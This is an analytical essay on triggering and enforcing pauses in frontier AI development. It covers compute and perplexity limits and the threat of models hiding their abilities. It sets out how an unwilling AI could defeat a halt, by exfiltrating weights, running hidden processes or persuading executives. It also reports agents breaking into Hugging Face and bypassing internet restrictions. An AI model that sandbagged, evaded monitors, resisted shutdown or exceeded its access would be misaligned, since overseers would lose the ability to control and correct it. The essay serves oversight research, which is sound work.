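A model can't underperform on a measurement that people take before they train it. Training compute is the number of calculations in a training run, and developers can estimate it from their plans. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need about $1.2\times10^{25}$ calculations. An official could see that figure in an application and refuse permission before the run began.

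Some laws already use compute in this way, though not to order a pause. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer must then meet extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks.

With a compute trigger, the buffer no longer has to cover deliberate underperformance or the delay between tests, but it does have to cover uncertainty about how much ability a given amount of compute will produce as methods improve. In an example Anthropic gives only to illustrate a rate of progress, developers use 3 times as much compute each year and get 3 times as much out of each calculation. At those rates, a developer would reach a limit of ten times today's compute in a little over two years. Its methods would by then be about ten times as efficient, so a training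 run at the limit would be equivalent to one using about a hundred times today's compute with today's methods.

AI systems can make this problem worse without any dishonesty. If a model helps its developer find more efficient training methods, its successors need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed compute limit triggers a pause at a higher level of ability. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, argued in a comparison of compute with perplexity that much of the speed-up in AI research appears to come from more efficient use of compute, which a limit on total compute would miss.

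Bengio and colleagues add that recent improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to answer questions. A count of training calculations leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. So a compute trigger is useful mainly as a first screen. Regulators can use it to identify training runs large enough to worry about, but not to predict what the resulting model will be able to do.

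### Limits based on perplexity

Perplexity is a measurement of the model itself, but it doesn't require the model to attempt a task. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $i$,

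$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the average negative log probability per token. If that average is 0.9, the perplexity is 2.46, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.46 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have an average of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

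In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry and published some of OpenAI's own figures. The values below 1 in press reports of his essay are log-perplexities, also called cross-entropy loss, which are the averages before exponentiation. Pachocki treats perplexity and log-perplexity as equivalent because each can be calculated from the other.

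He argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, new abilities should come mainly from better prediction, and a limit on prediction would restrain even abilities nobody has thought to test for. Mint's *Explained* quotes his claim that the measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

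This measurement also suits a pause that has to work without the model's help. The developer's software reads the model's probabilities directly and compares them with the real text, so the model has no answer to hold back. Pretraining also pushes the model towards better predictions at every step, and the text used for measurement can look just like the training text, so it is hard to see how a model could keep its score artificially poor during pretraining. This argument is based on how training works, and nobody has proved it for very capable models. It is weaker once later training has changed the model, so developers should take the measurement during pretraining. They should also prevent AI systems from altering the data or the measuring software without review.

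Developers can follow the score during pretraining, so they don't have to wait months between tests. If they agreed on a limit, they could stop a run before the score reached it.

OpenAI's main readings come from internal code that it kept out of training. The table gives the values that Free Press Journal reports, along with the corresponding perplexities, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

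| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 holds fluent conversations |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 reasons productively in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model begins to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More such abilities, though OpenAI does not know which |

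Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This is a good reason to want a limit that doesn't depend on a list of known dangers. It also makes the limit hard to set, because a developer that doesn't know what will happen at a score of 0.70 can't tell whether a limit of 0.70 is too cautious or not cautious enough.

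Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The industry would begin with a single limit and eventually have a series of them. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could produce a rush of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than work on monitoring could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea. But Pachocki set no initial limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so for now a developer could endorse the proposal without agreeing to stop at any particular point.

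Pachocki himself names four weaknesses of the measure.

Scores are hard to compare between companies, which train on different data, use different evaluation sets and may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one's tokens average 4 bytes (units of stored text) and the other's average 5. If the model with shorter tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.9, the other has 1.125, because each of its tokens covers more text. A developer near a limit could make its score worse just by switching to longer tokens. Measuring the loss per byte would remove this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested doing so when Microsoft published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its own models. Microsoft could compare that figure directly with OpenAI's only because it split text the same way and had OpenAI's permission to use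 its evaluation set.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It penalises confident wrong answers so heavily that it can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose one model gets 8 of 10 yes-or-no questions right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 60 percent. Its average loss is about 0.59. Another model gets 9 right but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99.9 percent, and its average loss is about 0.69. The more accurate model has the worse score, so a limit based on perplexity could permit it while stopping the less accurate one.

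The most serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining. A model can do much more when it writes out its reasoning before answering, but its perplexity doesn't improve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If he is right, a limit set just beyond GPT-4 might not have triggered a pause for GPT-5.2. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now.

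It isn't clear whether the graph's figures correct for a change OpenAI made after GPT-4 in how it splits text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of data.

No one knows how low the score can go, but the floor must be above zero because some text is unpredictable even in principle. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only a seventh if it is 0.20. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If the limits are evenly spaced, each step could therefore allow a larger gain in ability than the last.

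These weaknesses probably rule out perplexity as the only trigger. It could still be a useful addition to task tests, because it is least affected by the error that a buffer can't cover.

### When research itself speeds up

A developer can also observe the effects of AI systems doing real work. Anthropic's threshold for automated research uses a trigger of this kind, a doubling of the rate of progress. To judge whether the rate has doubled, Anthropic compares it with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

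In Anthropic's example, AI normally progresses 9-fold a year (3-fold from compute and 3-fold from efficiency). Doubling the rate fits two normal years of progress into one, and because progress compounds, the yearly total becomes 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

The example also shows how much automation the trigger would require. If compute keeps growing 3-fold a year because chips and data centres take time to build, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold to reach the trigger of 81-fold progress. That is three normal years of efficiency gains in one. AI could make efficiency research twice as fast and total progress would still be only 27-fold. Anthropic also points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its speed, so researchers might become much more productive well before the threshold is met.

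An advantage of this kind of trigger is that a model that holds back its ability while doing real research slows the acceleration that people are worried about. If the model aims to speed up research, holding back works against that goal in a way that hiding the ability on a test doesn't. But a model may have other dangerous abilities that its research work never reveals, and it could save its best research for a time when nobody is measuring.

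The reading may also depend on test scores. If progress means the improvement in scores from one model to the next, underperformance by a constant amount doesn't change the measured rate, but the rate will look too low when models start hiding ability or hide more of it. For example, if three successive models have true abilities of 50, 60 and 70 points and only the last one holds back, by 5 points, progress appears to slow from 10 points to 5 when it hasn't slowed. Anthropic's alternative condition is that its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Much of the evidence for judging that would also come from tasks on which the models could underperform.

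It also takes time to establish a rate. After three months, effective compute would have grown about 1.7-fold at the normal rate in Anthropic's example and 3-fold at the doubled rate. Even if the company could measure that difference clearly, it might wait to see whether the faster pace would last. Anthropic also counts progress that it expects, which lets it act on a forecast. That is sensible but leaves more room for disagreement.

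People can also disagree about why progress sped up. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's improvement in perplexity accelerated steeply in 2026, which the company attributed mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. A company under Anthropic's rule could explain a doubled rate the same way and say that the threshold hadn't been met. The rule partly guards against this by requiring only that automation plausibly played a substantial role.

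### Acting on doubt

A developer could combine these triggers and pause when any one of them fired. That would help against a model that hides its abilities, since the model would have no influence over a compute limit and probably little over a perplexity limit. But each added trigger would also stop a larger number of harmless models, and the developer would still have to decide what to do when the readings were unclear.

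Under an ordinary threshold, the developer acts when tests show that the model has a dangerous ability, and work continues if the results are unclear. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to act unless it can show that the model *lacks* the ability. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop to the developer, so unclear results count in favour of stopping.

This makes a large difference when testers suspect underperformance. Suppose that, before testing, a new model has a 30 percent chance of having a dangerous ability. Models without the ability always score low. Models with it score low only 10 percent of the time, because of ordinary errors. If the new model scores low, the chance that it has the ability falls to

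$$\frac{0.3\times0.1}{0.3\times0.1+0.7\times1} \approx 4\%$$

Now suppose that models with the dangerous ability might hide it, and so score low half the time. After the same low score, the chance that the model has the ability is about 18 percent. A developer that stops only when the ability is more likely than not would carry on in both cases. A developer that must get the chance below 5 percent could carry on in the first case but not the second. The 5 percent rule gives the developer a reason to stop when the model might be holding back, though it doesn't show by how much.

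Google DeepMind's draft thresholds for models that might undermine human control use this wording, and in 2025 several developers applied the same reasoning to models that might help with biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, which is similar in effect, applies once it is plausible that a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that the system will not commit such sabotage.

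The timing affects how hard that argument is to make. Anthropic expects that developers who first have to make it when the risk is "merely plausible" can keep it fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, they will probably also need restrictions on the model's access, monitoring, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. This is a good reason to set the trigger early, because developers would then have to make their first safety arguments about models that are less able to spoil the evidence.

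The rule would stop many harmless models. In the example where capable models might hide the ability, about 82 percent of the models that score low are harmless, but a developer that required the chance of danger to be below 5 percent would stop them all. It would have to judge whether the remaining 18 percent justified that. How strict the rule is also depends on who applies it. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 20 percent chance, a 1 percent chance or any chance at all, and a company in a hurry could decide that weak evidence had ruled the danger out. Anthropic says it is particularly important that the outside reviewers it chooses for its risk reports know how evaluations can mislead. Such reviewers would make it harder to apply the rule loosely, provided the company took their doubts into account.

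If every capable model could hide its ability perfectly, testers would learn nothing from a low score. In the example, the chance of a dangerous ability would stay at 30 percent however many tests the model failed. The developer would then need evidence that didn't depend on the model's effort, such as evidence that the new model used less compute and had a worse perplexity than an older model known to be harmless. Even that would not be enough if the new model had received much better training after pretraining, as the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests.

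## Whether a halt can be carried out without the AI's compliance

After a trigger fires, people still have to carry out the halt. They can halt work that hasn't begun by not starting it, but a model that is already running may be able to interfere, depending on what people have connected it to. In the table, an unwilling AI is one that would prevent the halt if it could.

| What people halt | Who acts | What the halt consists of | What an unwilling AI would have to do to defeat it |
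|---|---|---|---|
| A planned pretraining run | Executives and the staff who assign computers | Nobody starts the run, and the machines go to other work | The future model can do nothing, because it doesn't exist. An existing model would have to start a run in secret or change the executives' minds |
| A training run in progress | The engineers who manage the run | They end the run's processes and lock or delete the last saved copy | Restart the run from a saved copy, or keep it going while the engineers believe it has ended |
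| Public access | The team that operates the service | Servers stop answering customers' requests | Already have a copy running outside the company |
| Internal use | Managers and security staff | They withdraw permission for employees and programs to call the model | Get access some other way, or do forbidden work in the course of permitted work |
| Agents already at work | Security staff and the people who run the machines | They end the agents' processes, cancel their passwords and cut their network connections | Keep a process running that nobody knows about, or move to machines the company doesn't control |
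| Stored weights | The staff who control storage | They lock or delete every copy | Have copied the weights somewhere else beforehand |

### Runs, releases and internal use

If a halt cancels a planned training run, the only AI that could try to carry it out anyway is one that already exists. Training a frontier successor in secret would take thousands of chips for weeks, and the people waiting to use those chips would probably notice. They would be less likely to notice at a company where AI agents assign the chips and report on how staff use them.

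Stopping a training run is relatively simple during pretraining, when the model has no tools to affect anything else. In reinforcement learning, developers often let the model work as an agent that runs commands on real computers. Stopping such a run may involve the same difficulties as stopping an agent in ordinary use.

A developer that has kept a model's weights private can withdraw the model from the public by stopping its servers from answering requests. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, whether or not the model would comply with a halt.

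A partial halt to internal use depends more on the model's compliance than a complete one does. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. If an engineer asks the model to speed up a tool for safety tests and the change also speeds up ordinary training, someone has to notice and decide whether it breaks the rule. Under a complete halt, nobody has to sort permitted work from forbidden work or trust the model's account of what it did.

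### Agents and weights

A developer can stop an agent by telling it to stop, ending its processes, or disconnecting its machines. An instruction works only if the agent obeys. The other two methods can work even if the agent resists, but only if it can't change the controls they rely on and people know where every copy of it is running.

An agent that doesn't resist shutdown can still leave work running after it stops. Suppose an agent starts an overnight job on another machine, then shuts down as soon as its operators ask. The job continues. An agent that actively supported oversight would have mentioned the job, but if the agent is merely non-resistant, the operators need their own record of what it started. The condition that Soares and colleagues set for systems an AI builds would cover part of this problem, but a non-resistant agent may not meet that condition.

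A halt is also easier to enforce if the AI has no warning. An unwilling agent that learns of a halt a week ahead has time to prepare, which it would not have if it suddenly lost its network connection. Developers publish their thresholds and sometimes announce their pauses, which is good for public accountability, but they can still keep the exact time of a shutdown from the agents it covers.

Stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. The danger is that a copy has already left the company's control. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 1 gigabit a second can send in about four and a half hours. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, sending the file takes more than 18 days, which gives people much longer to notice. Compressing the file would shorten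 both times. The limit works whether a thief or the model itself is sending the file, but the company has to enforce it with equipment that its AI agents can't reprogram.

Developers can design several kinds of halt that an unwilling AI would find hard to defeat. All of them require people to keep control of some machines, passwords and records that the AI can't alter. Keeping that control becomes harder as developers give more of their own work to AI.

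### How much of the developer's work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic calls the count conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The figure covers only new code, so people may have written much of the older code the company still relies on.

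Engineers direct and review this work, but they now have far more to check. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website.

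Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On the same scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed, more than 90 percent of the work is at least collaborative, with AI doing large portions of a task under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

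In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. All these figures come from Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent.

METR, an outside group, reviewed internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remain in control of the process and mostly use the models as research assistants. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger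 role soon". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Engineers who write most of their code with AI can still switch off a machine, but they may rely on AI-written software to monitor the machines and carry out their commands. Suppose a company has three separate ways to stop its agents, each with a 5 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one misaligned model has worked on all three and disabled them, the chance of total failure rises to about 1 percent, roughly 80 times higher. A fourth control of the same kind would hardly help if the same model had worked on that one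 too. A control that people built and tested themselves would help more, even a crude one such as cutting the power.

Even a perfect halt would not undo what a misaligned model had already done to its successor's training. In its scaling policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activities and analyse the logs with AI. It also suggests dividing up access so that no model has excessive opportunities for sabotage. Limiting access helps a halt directly, because people have fewer machines to search when an agent can reach only a few.

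### A gate that can refuse everything

Anthropic can already stop individual actions without the agent's consent. According to Mint, an online monitor checks all of its agents' actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than 1 billion decisions in August and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

Staff could in principle halt the agents by setting a gate like this to refuse everything. That should be easier than the monitor's usual job, because the monitor wouldn't have to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. But the gate would have to cover every agent. If 0.1 percent of 30,000 agents were running outside it, 30 would carry on. The gate would also have to close quickly. A billion decisions a month is about 22,000 a minute, so if staff took ten minutes to close the gate, the agents would make more than 200,000 further decisions. A company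 can find out how long closing it takes by practising.

Partial halts depend on the monitor's judgement, which may be getting less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They report that many of these properties are weakening in frontier models, some faster than they had expected. They add that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. If the monitor is a copy or close relative of the model it watches, the two may share a fault, and the developer would then be relying on one misaligned model to restrain another.

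Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes a similar decline at OpenAI, which reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. He says the company can rely on this method less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning down. A gate that refuses everything works even if the model's reasoning is dishonest and the monitor is unsophisticated.

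A company that stopped all its AI systems would lose the ones that help with security. One Anthropic system analyses what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which only about 50 reach a person. If people had to read all 100,000, at ten minutes each, the company would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Stopped agents would produce no new transcripts, but investigators looking for an undetected fault would want to search the old ones.

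A developer that pauses at a capability threshold can stop the models above it and keep using older, weaker ones for security and review. An older model may miss things that a newer one has hidden, but it is less likely to have the abilities that prompted the pause, and staff already have some experience of its mistakes.

This arrangement relies on people still running the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one possible future in which AI systems design and build their successors, while most of the people involved work on oversight and verification. Anthropic suggests that well-aligned models might solve the remaining alignment problems, or might be "sufficiently wise to halt development if not". A developer that counted on this would be letting the AI decide whether to pause, which is what a capability trigger is meant to avoid.

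### Two incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it then moved to contain them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training.

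Business Standard reports that an internal OpenAI model got past security safeguards in September and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the event to 20 September and says it involved an agent in a training run, which OpenAI stopped. A wider pause followed.

Both times, the agents reached systems they were not supposed to reach, even though they were in a leading developer's own tests and training, where one might expect it to have the most control. These cases may not be unusual. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that developers and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents behaving problematically. Some of those cases came from the companies'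 own deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the total is a poor guide to how often containment fails in ordinary use. But a developer planning a halt shouldn't assume that its agents are running only on the systems where it put them.

People could still stop a run, at least in September. In July they lacked the necessary information, because OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until a week after it had ended. Being able to switch the agents off did not help Hugging Face during that week. A capability-triggered pause would avoid some of this delay, since people would stop every agent above the threshold without first working out which ones had misbehaved. This pause would also miss any agent that had already moved to someone else's machines.

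Neither incident shows much about how an AI determined to keep running would behave. METR judged that the July agents mainly wanted to find out how their evaluation would be scored, which doesn't obviously require preventing a halt. Business Standard's report on the September incident mentions no attempt by the model to prevent or delay the pause, and Pachocki mentions none in his comments on the July attack. But a news report and a general essay could easily omit such an attempt, so this is only weak evidence that none occurred. In laboratory experiments, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though researchers dispute how much such artificial set-ups reveal about real use.

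Developers can probably stop current agents once they know about them. It is much less certain that they could stop agents that had planned for a shutdown, and the failures of containment are a reason to doubt it. An agent that can leave its test environment while pursuing some other aim might also be able to leave to avoid being switched off.

### Persuading the people who decide

An AI that can't defeat a halt by technical means might still persuade people not to order one. Being able to cut the network or lock the weights doesn't help if the people who control the equipment have been persuaded not to use it. Persuasion could even save a planned pretraining run, which is otherwise the hardest thing for an existing model to protect.

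*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade people, so the results are evidence of ability and don't show that any model would try to talk its developer out of a pause. An executive deciding on a pause is also in a different position from someone deciding whether to donate. The executive may have days to think and colleagues who disagree, and will probably know that the AI has a possible interest in the decision.

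The July attack provides a little evidence about how agents behave. Pachocki says the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, even though they broke other rules. He doesn't expect such restraint to last in every system. He predicts that as AI gains more agency, some agents will pursue their own objectives and get people to work with them by "bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them".

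A model might be able to undermine a pause without mentioning it. Staff who rely on it to analyse test results, estimate costs and draft memos could receive work that consistently makes stopping look a little more expensive or a little less urgent. This would be hard to distinguish from honest advice, since a sound model might also advise against a particular pause. Many employees may also oppose a halt without any encouragement. The Indian Express reports that, in METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-reports like these are often too high, but staff who believe them would expect to lose most of their output if the company stopped using the model, and would need very little persuasion to want an exception.

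Developers can make themselves harder for an AI to persuade. They can keep the model out of the discussion and have people write the case for and against stopping. They can let any one of several senior people order a halt, so that an AI would have to win over all of them to prevent one, although colleagues who read the same misleading memo might all make the same mistake. They can also have work stop automatically at the threshold. If executives have to order each halt, an AI only has to make them hesitate, whereas with an automatic stop it has to persuade people to make an exception, which others in the company can see and question.

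## How much protection a pause gives against faults no one has seen

A pause can keep models from becoming more capable, reduce what existing models can access, and give researchers time to look for faults. But even if it starts on time and everyone complies, it does not repair faults in models that have already been trained. How much a pause helps depends mostly on which model has the fault.

### Which model has the fault

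A hypothetical company has two models and plans a third. Customers and staff have used the first, Alder, for a year. The second, Birch, has just reached the capability threshold. The company has not started training the third, Cedar.

If the fault is in Alder, cancelling Cedar doesn't fix it, and Alder goes on answering customers and writing code. The company could reduce the danger by withdrawing Alder or limiting its access, but few pause policies cover models that have been in use for a long time without trouble. Halting new releases doesn't help either. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). That pause keeps a fault in a new model away from the public, but customers still have the models already released. A pause could even increase the risk from Alder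 if staff gave it jobs they had been saving for Birch.

A fault in Birch is more urgent because Birch already has the worrying ability that led people to set a threshold. Stopping Cedar may prevent the fault from spreading to a successor, but protecting against Birch itself means keeping it away from customers, internal work and sensitive systems. Researchers will still want to run Birch to study it, which also creates exposure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in a test. A few researchers with an isolated copy are a much smaller risk than thousands of employees using the model every day, but the company shouldn't count the risk as zero.

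If the fault would first arise in Cedar, the pause protects people from it completely for as long as it lasts. But nobody can find the fault during the pause, because no model has it yet. Researchers can look for similar faults in Alder and Birch and improve their methods, but they won't know how well those methods work on Cedar until they train it. A cap on capability therefore works best against faults that researchers can't yet study directly.

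The company may also have missed a dangerous ability. Suppose Birch can break into well-defended computer systems, but the tests for that ability fail to detect it. If those tests were supposed to trigger the pause, no pause begins. If Birch reached a different threshold, the company stops it anyway and is protected by luck. Testers may then discover the missed ability during the pause as they find better prompts and tools. Those prompts and tools can also make Alder more capable than it was when the company tested it, without further training. So a company that pauses should keep testing its existing models and be ready to withdraw any that turn out to be above the threshold.

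### A year of risk

An invented example gives a sense of how much difference a pause makes. Suppose that a model at the threshold has an unseen fault, which causes serious harm at a rate of 0.2 percent a month. If development continues, each new model inherits the fault, and the rate doubles every four months as the models become more capable. After $t$ months without a pause, the monthly rate is

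$$h(t) = 0.002\cdot 2^{t/4}$$

To find the chance of harm over a year, add up the rate over the twelve months:

$$H = \int_0^{12} 0.002\cdot 2^{t/4}\,dt = 0.002\cdot\frac{4}{\ln 2}\cdot\left(2^{3}-1\right) \approx 0.081$$

The chance of at least one serious harm is then $1-e^{-H}$, or about 7.8 percent.

With a twelve-month pause, the rate stays at 0.2 percent. The total is 12 times 0.002, or 0.024, so the chance of harm is 2.4 percent.

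A six-month pause can end in two ways. If the developer resumes at the normal pace from where it stopped, the second half of the year looks like the first half of a year without a pause:

$$H = 6\cdot0.002 + \int_0^{6} 0.002\cdot 2^{t/4}\,dt \approx 0.033$$

But the developer may have stored up chips and ideas during the pause. In the worst case, it jumps to the models it would have had without the pause, and the integral runs from month 6 to month 12 instead. That brings the total to about 0.072.

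| Plan | Chance of serious harm in the year | Monthly rate at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Twelve-month pause | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Six-month pause, then normal growth | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Six-month pause, then a jump to the old trend | 6.9% | 1.6% |

Without a pause, more than half of the year's risk comes in the last four months, when the models are most capable. This is why a six-month pause followed by normal growth reduces the year's risk nearly as much as a twelve-month pause, and why the six-month pause loses most of its benefit if capabilities then jump back to the old trend.

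The benefit also depends on how fast the risk would have grown. If the risk doubled every two months, a year without a pause would carry a 30 percent chance of harm. If it doubled once in the year, the chance would be 3.4 percent. A twelve-month pause lowers either figure to 2.4 percent, so it reduces the risk far more when the risk is growing quickly. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Risk may not speed up by the same factor as progress, but faster progress makes the higher figure harder to dismiss.

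All this assumes that people use the model the same way throughout the pause. If the company halved the model's exposure and the risk fell in proportion, a twelve-month pause would bring the chance of harm down to 1.2 percent. But if the company stopped training and kept giving the existing model access to more of its systems, so that the risk from that access doubled every four months, the chance of harm would be back at 7.8 percent, the same as with no pause. This is a realistic worry, given how quickly developers have been handing work to their models.

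The table also stops at month twelve, but the fault can still cause harm after that. If the developer ends a twelve-month pause without finding the fault and then resumes at the normal pace, the second year carries the same 7.8 percent risk as the first year would have without the pause. The pause postpones that risk and adds slightly to it, because people also use the faulty model during the pause. By the time the developer reaches the capability it would have had at month twelve without pausing, the total chance of harm is about 10 percent.

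An extra year without a catastrophe has value in itself, but to reach more capable AI safely, researchers have to use the time to find or fix the fault. In this example, the twelve-month pause lowers the total risk only if it gives researchers at least a 29 percent chance of finding and fixing a fault they would otherwise have missed. If the company also took the model out of use, there would be almost no risk during the pause, and even a small chance of finding the fault would be enough to lower the total risk.

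In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted this condition. He wanted companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and said they "must make wise use of the time" they gained. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research, because researchers would start with the easiest improvements. That seems likely for known problems but is less clear for unseen faults, where researchers could spend the first year building tools that find nothing until the third year.

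### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. One of the measures he announced was a short waiting period at Anthropic, the clearest recent attempt to set aside time for studying a new model.

For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of performance, Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without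 human involvement, and to give human researchers time to study the new model.

Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would initially last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. It would cover models much more capable than earlier ones, and safety work would again be exempt. Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them. He says the company may lengthen its 14-day wait over time, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

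This is a capability-triggered pause with a very narrow halt, since it bars the model from only one kind of work. In the invented company, Birch would have to wait before helping build Cedar, but staff could keep building Cedar with Alder's help. How much this slows progress depends on how often new models arrive. If the company finished a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research for about 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait for 75 percent.

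The wait reduces the chance that a fault in Birch passes to Cedar before anyone has examined Birch properly. The exemption for safety work weakens this protection, because a misaligned model could help write its successors' tests during the waiting period. But excluding the new model from safety research would force researchers to search for faults with weaker tools. A reasonable compromise would be to let the new model propose tests and analyses, and have people or an older model check them before anyone relies on them.

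### What clean tests can show

Two weeks of testing can tell researchers something about how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of its runs and testers check $n$ runs. If the runs are independent and the testers notice every failure, the chance that they see none is $(1-p)^n$. When $n$ clean runs have gone by, the testers can rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a result less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

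$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

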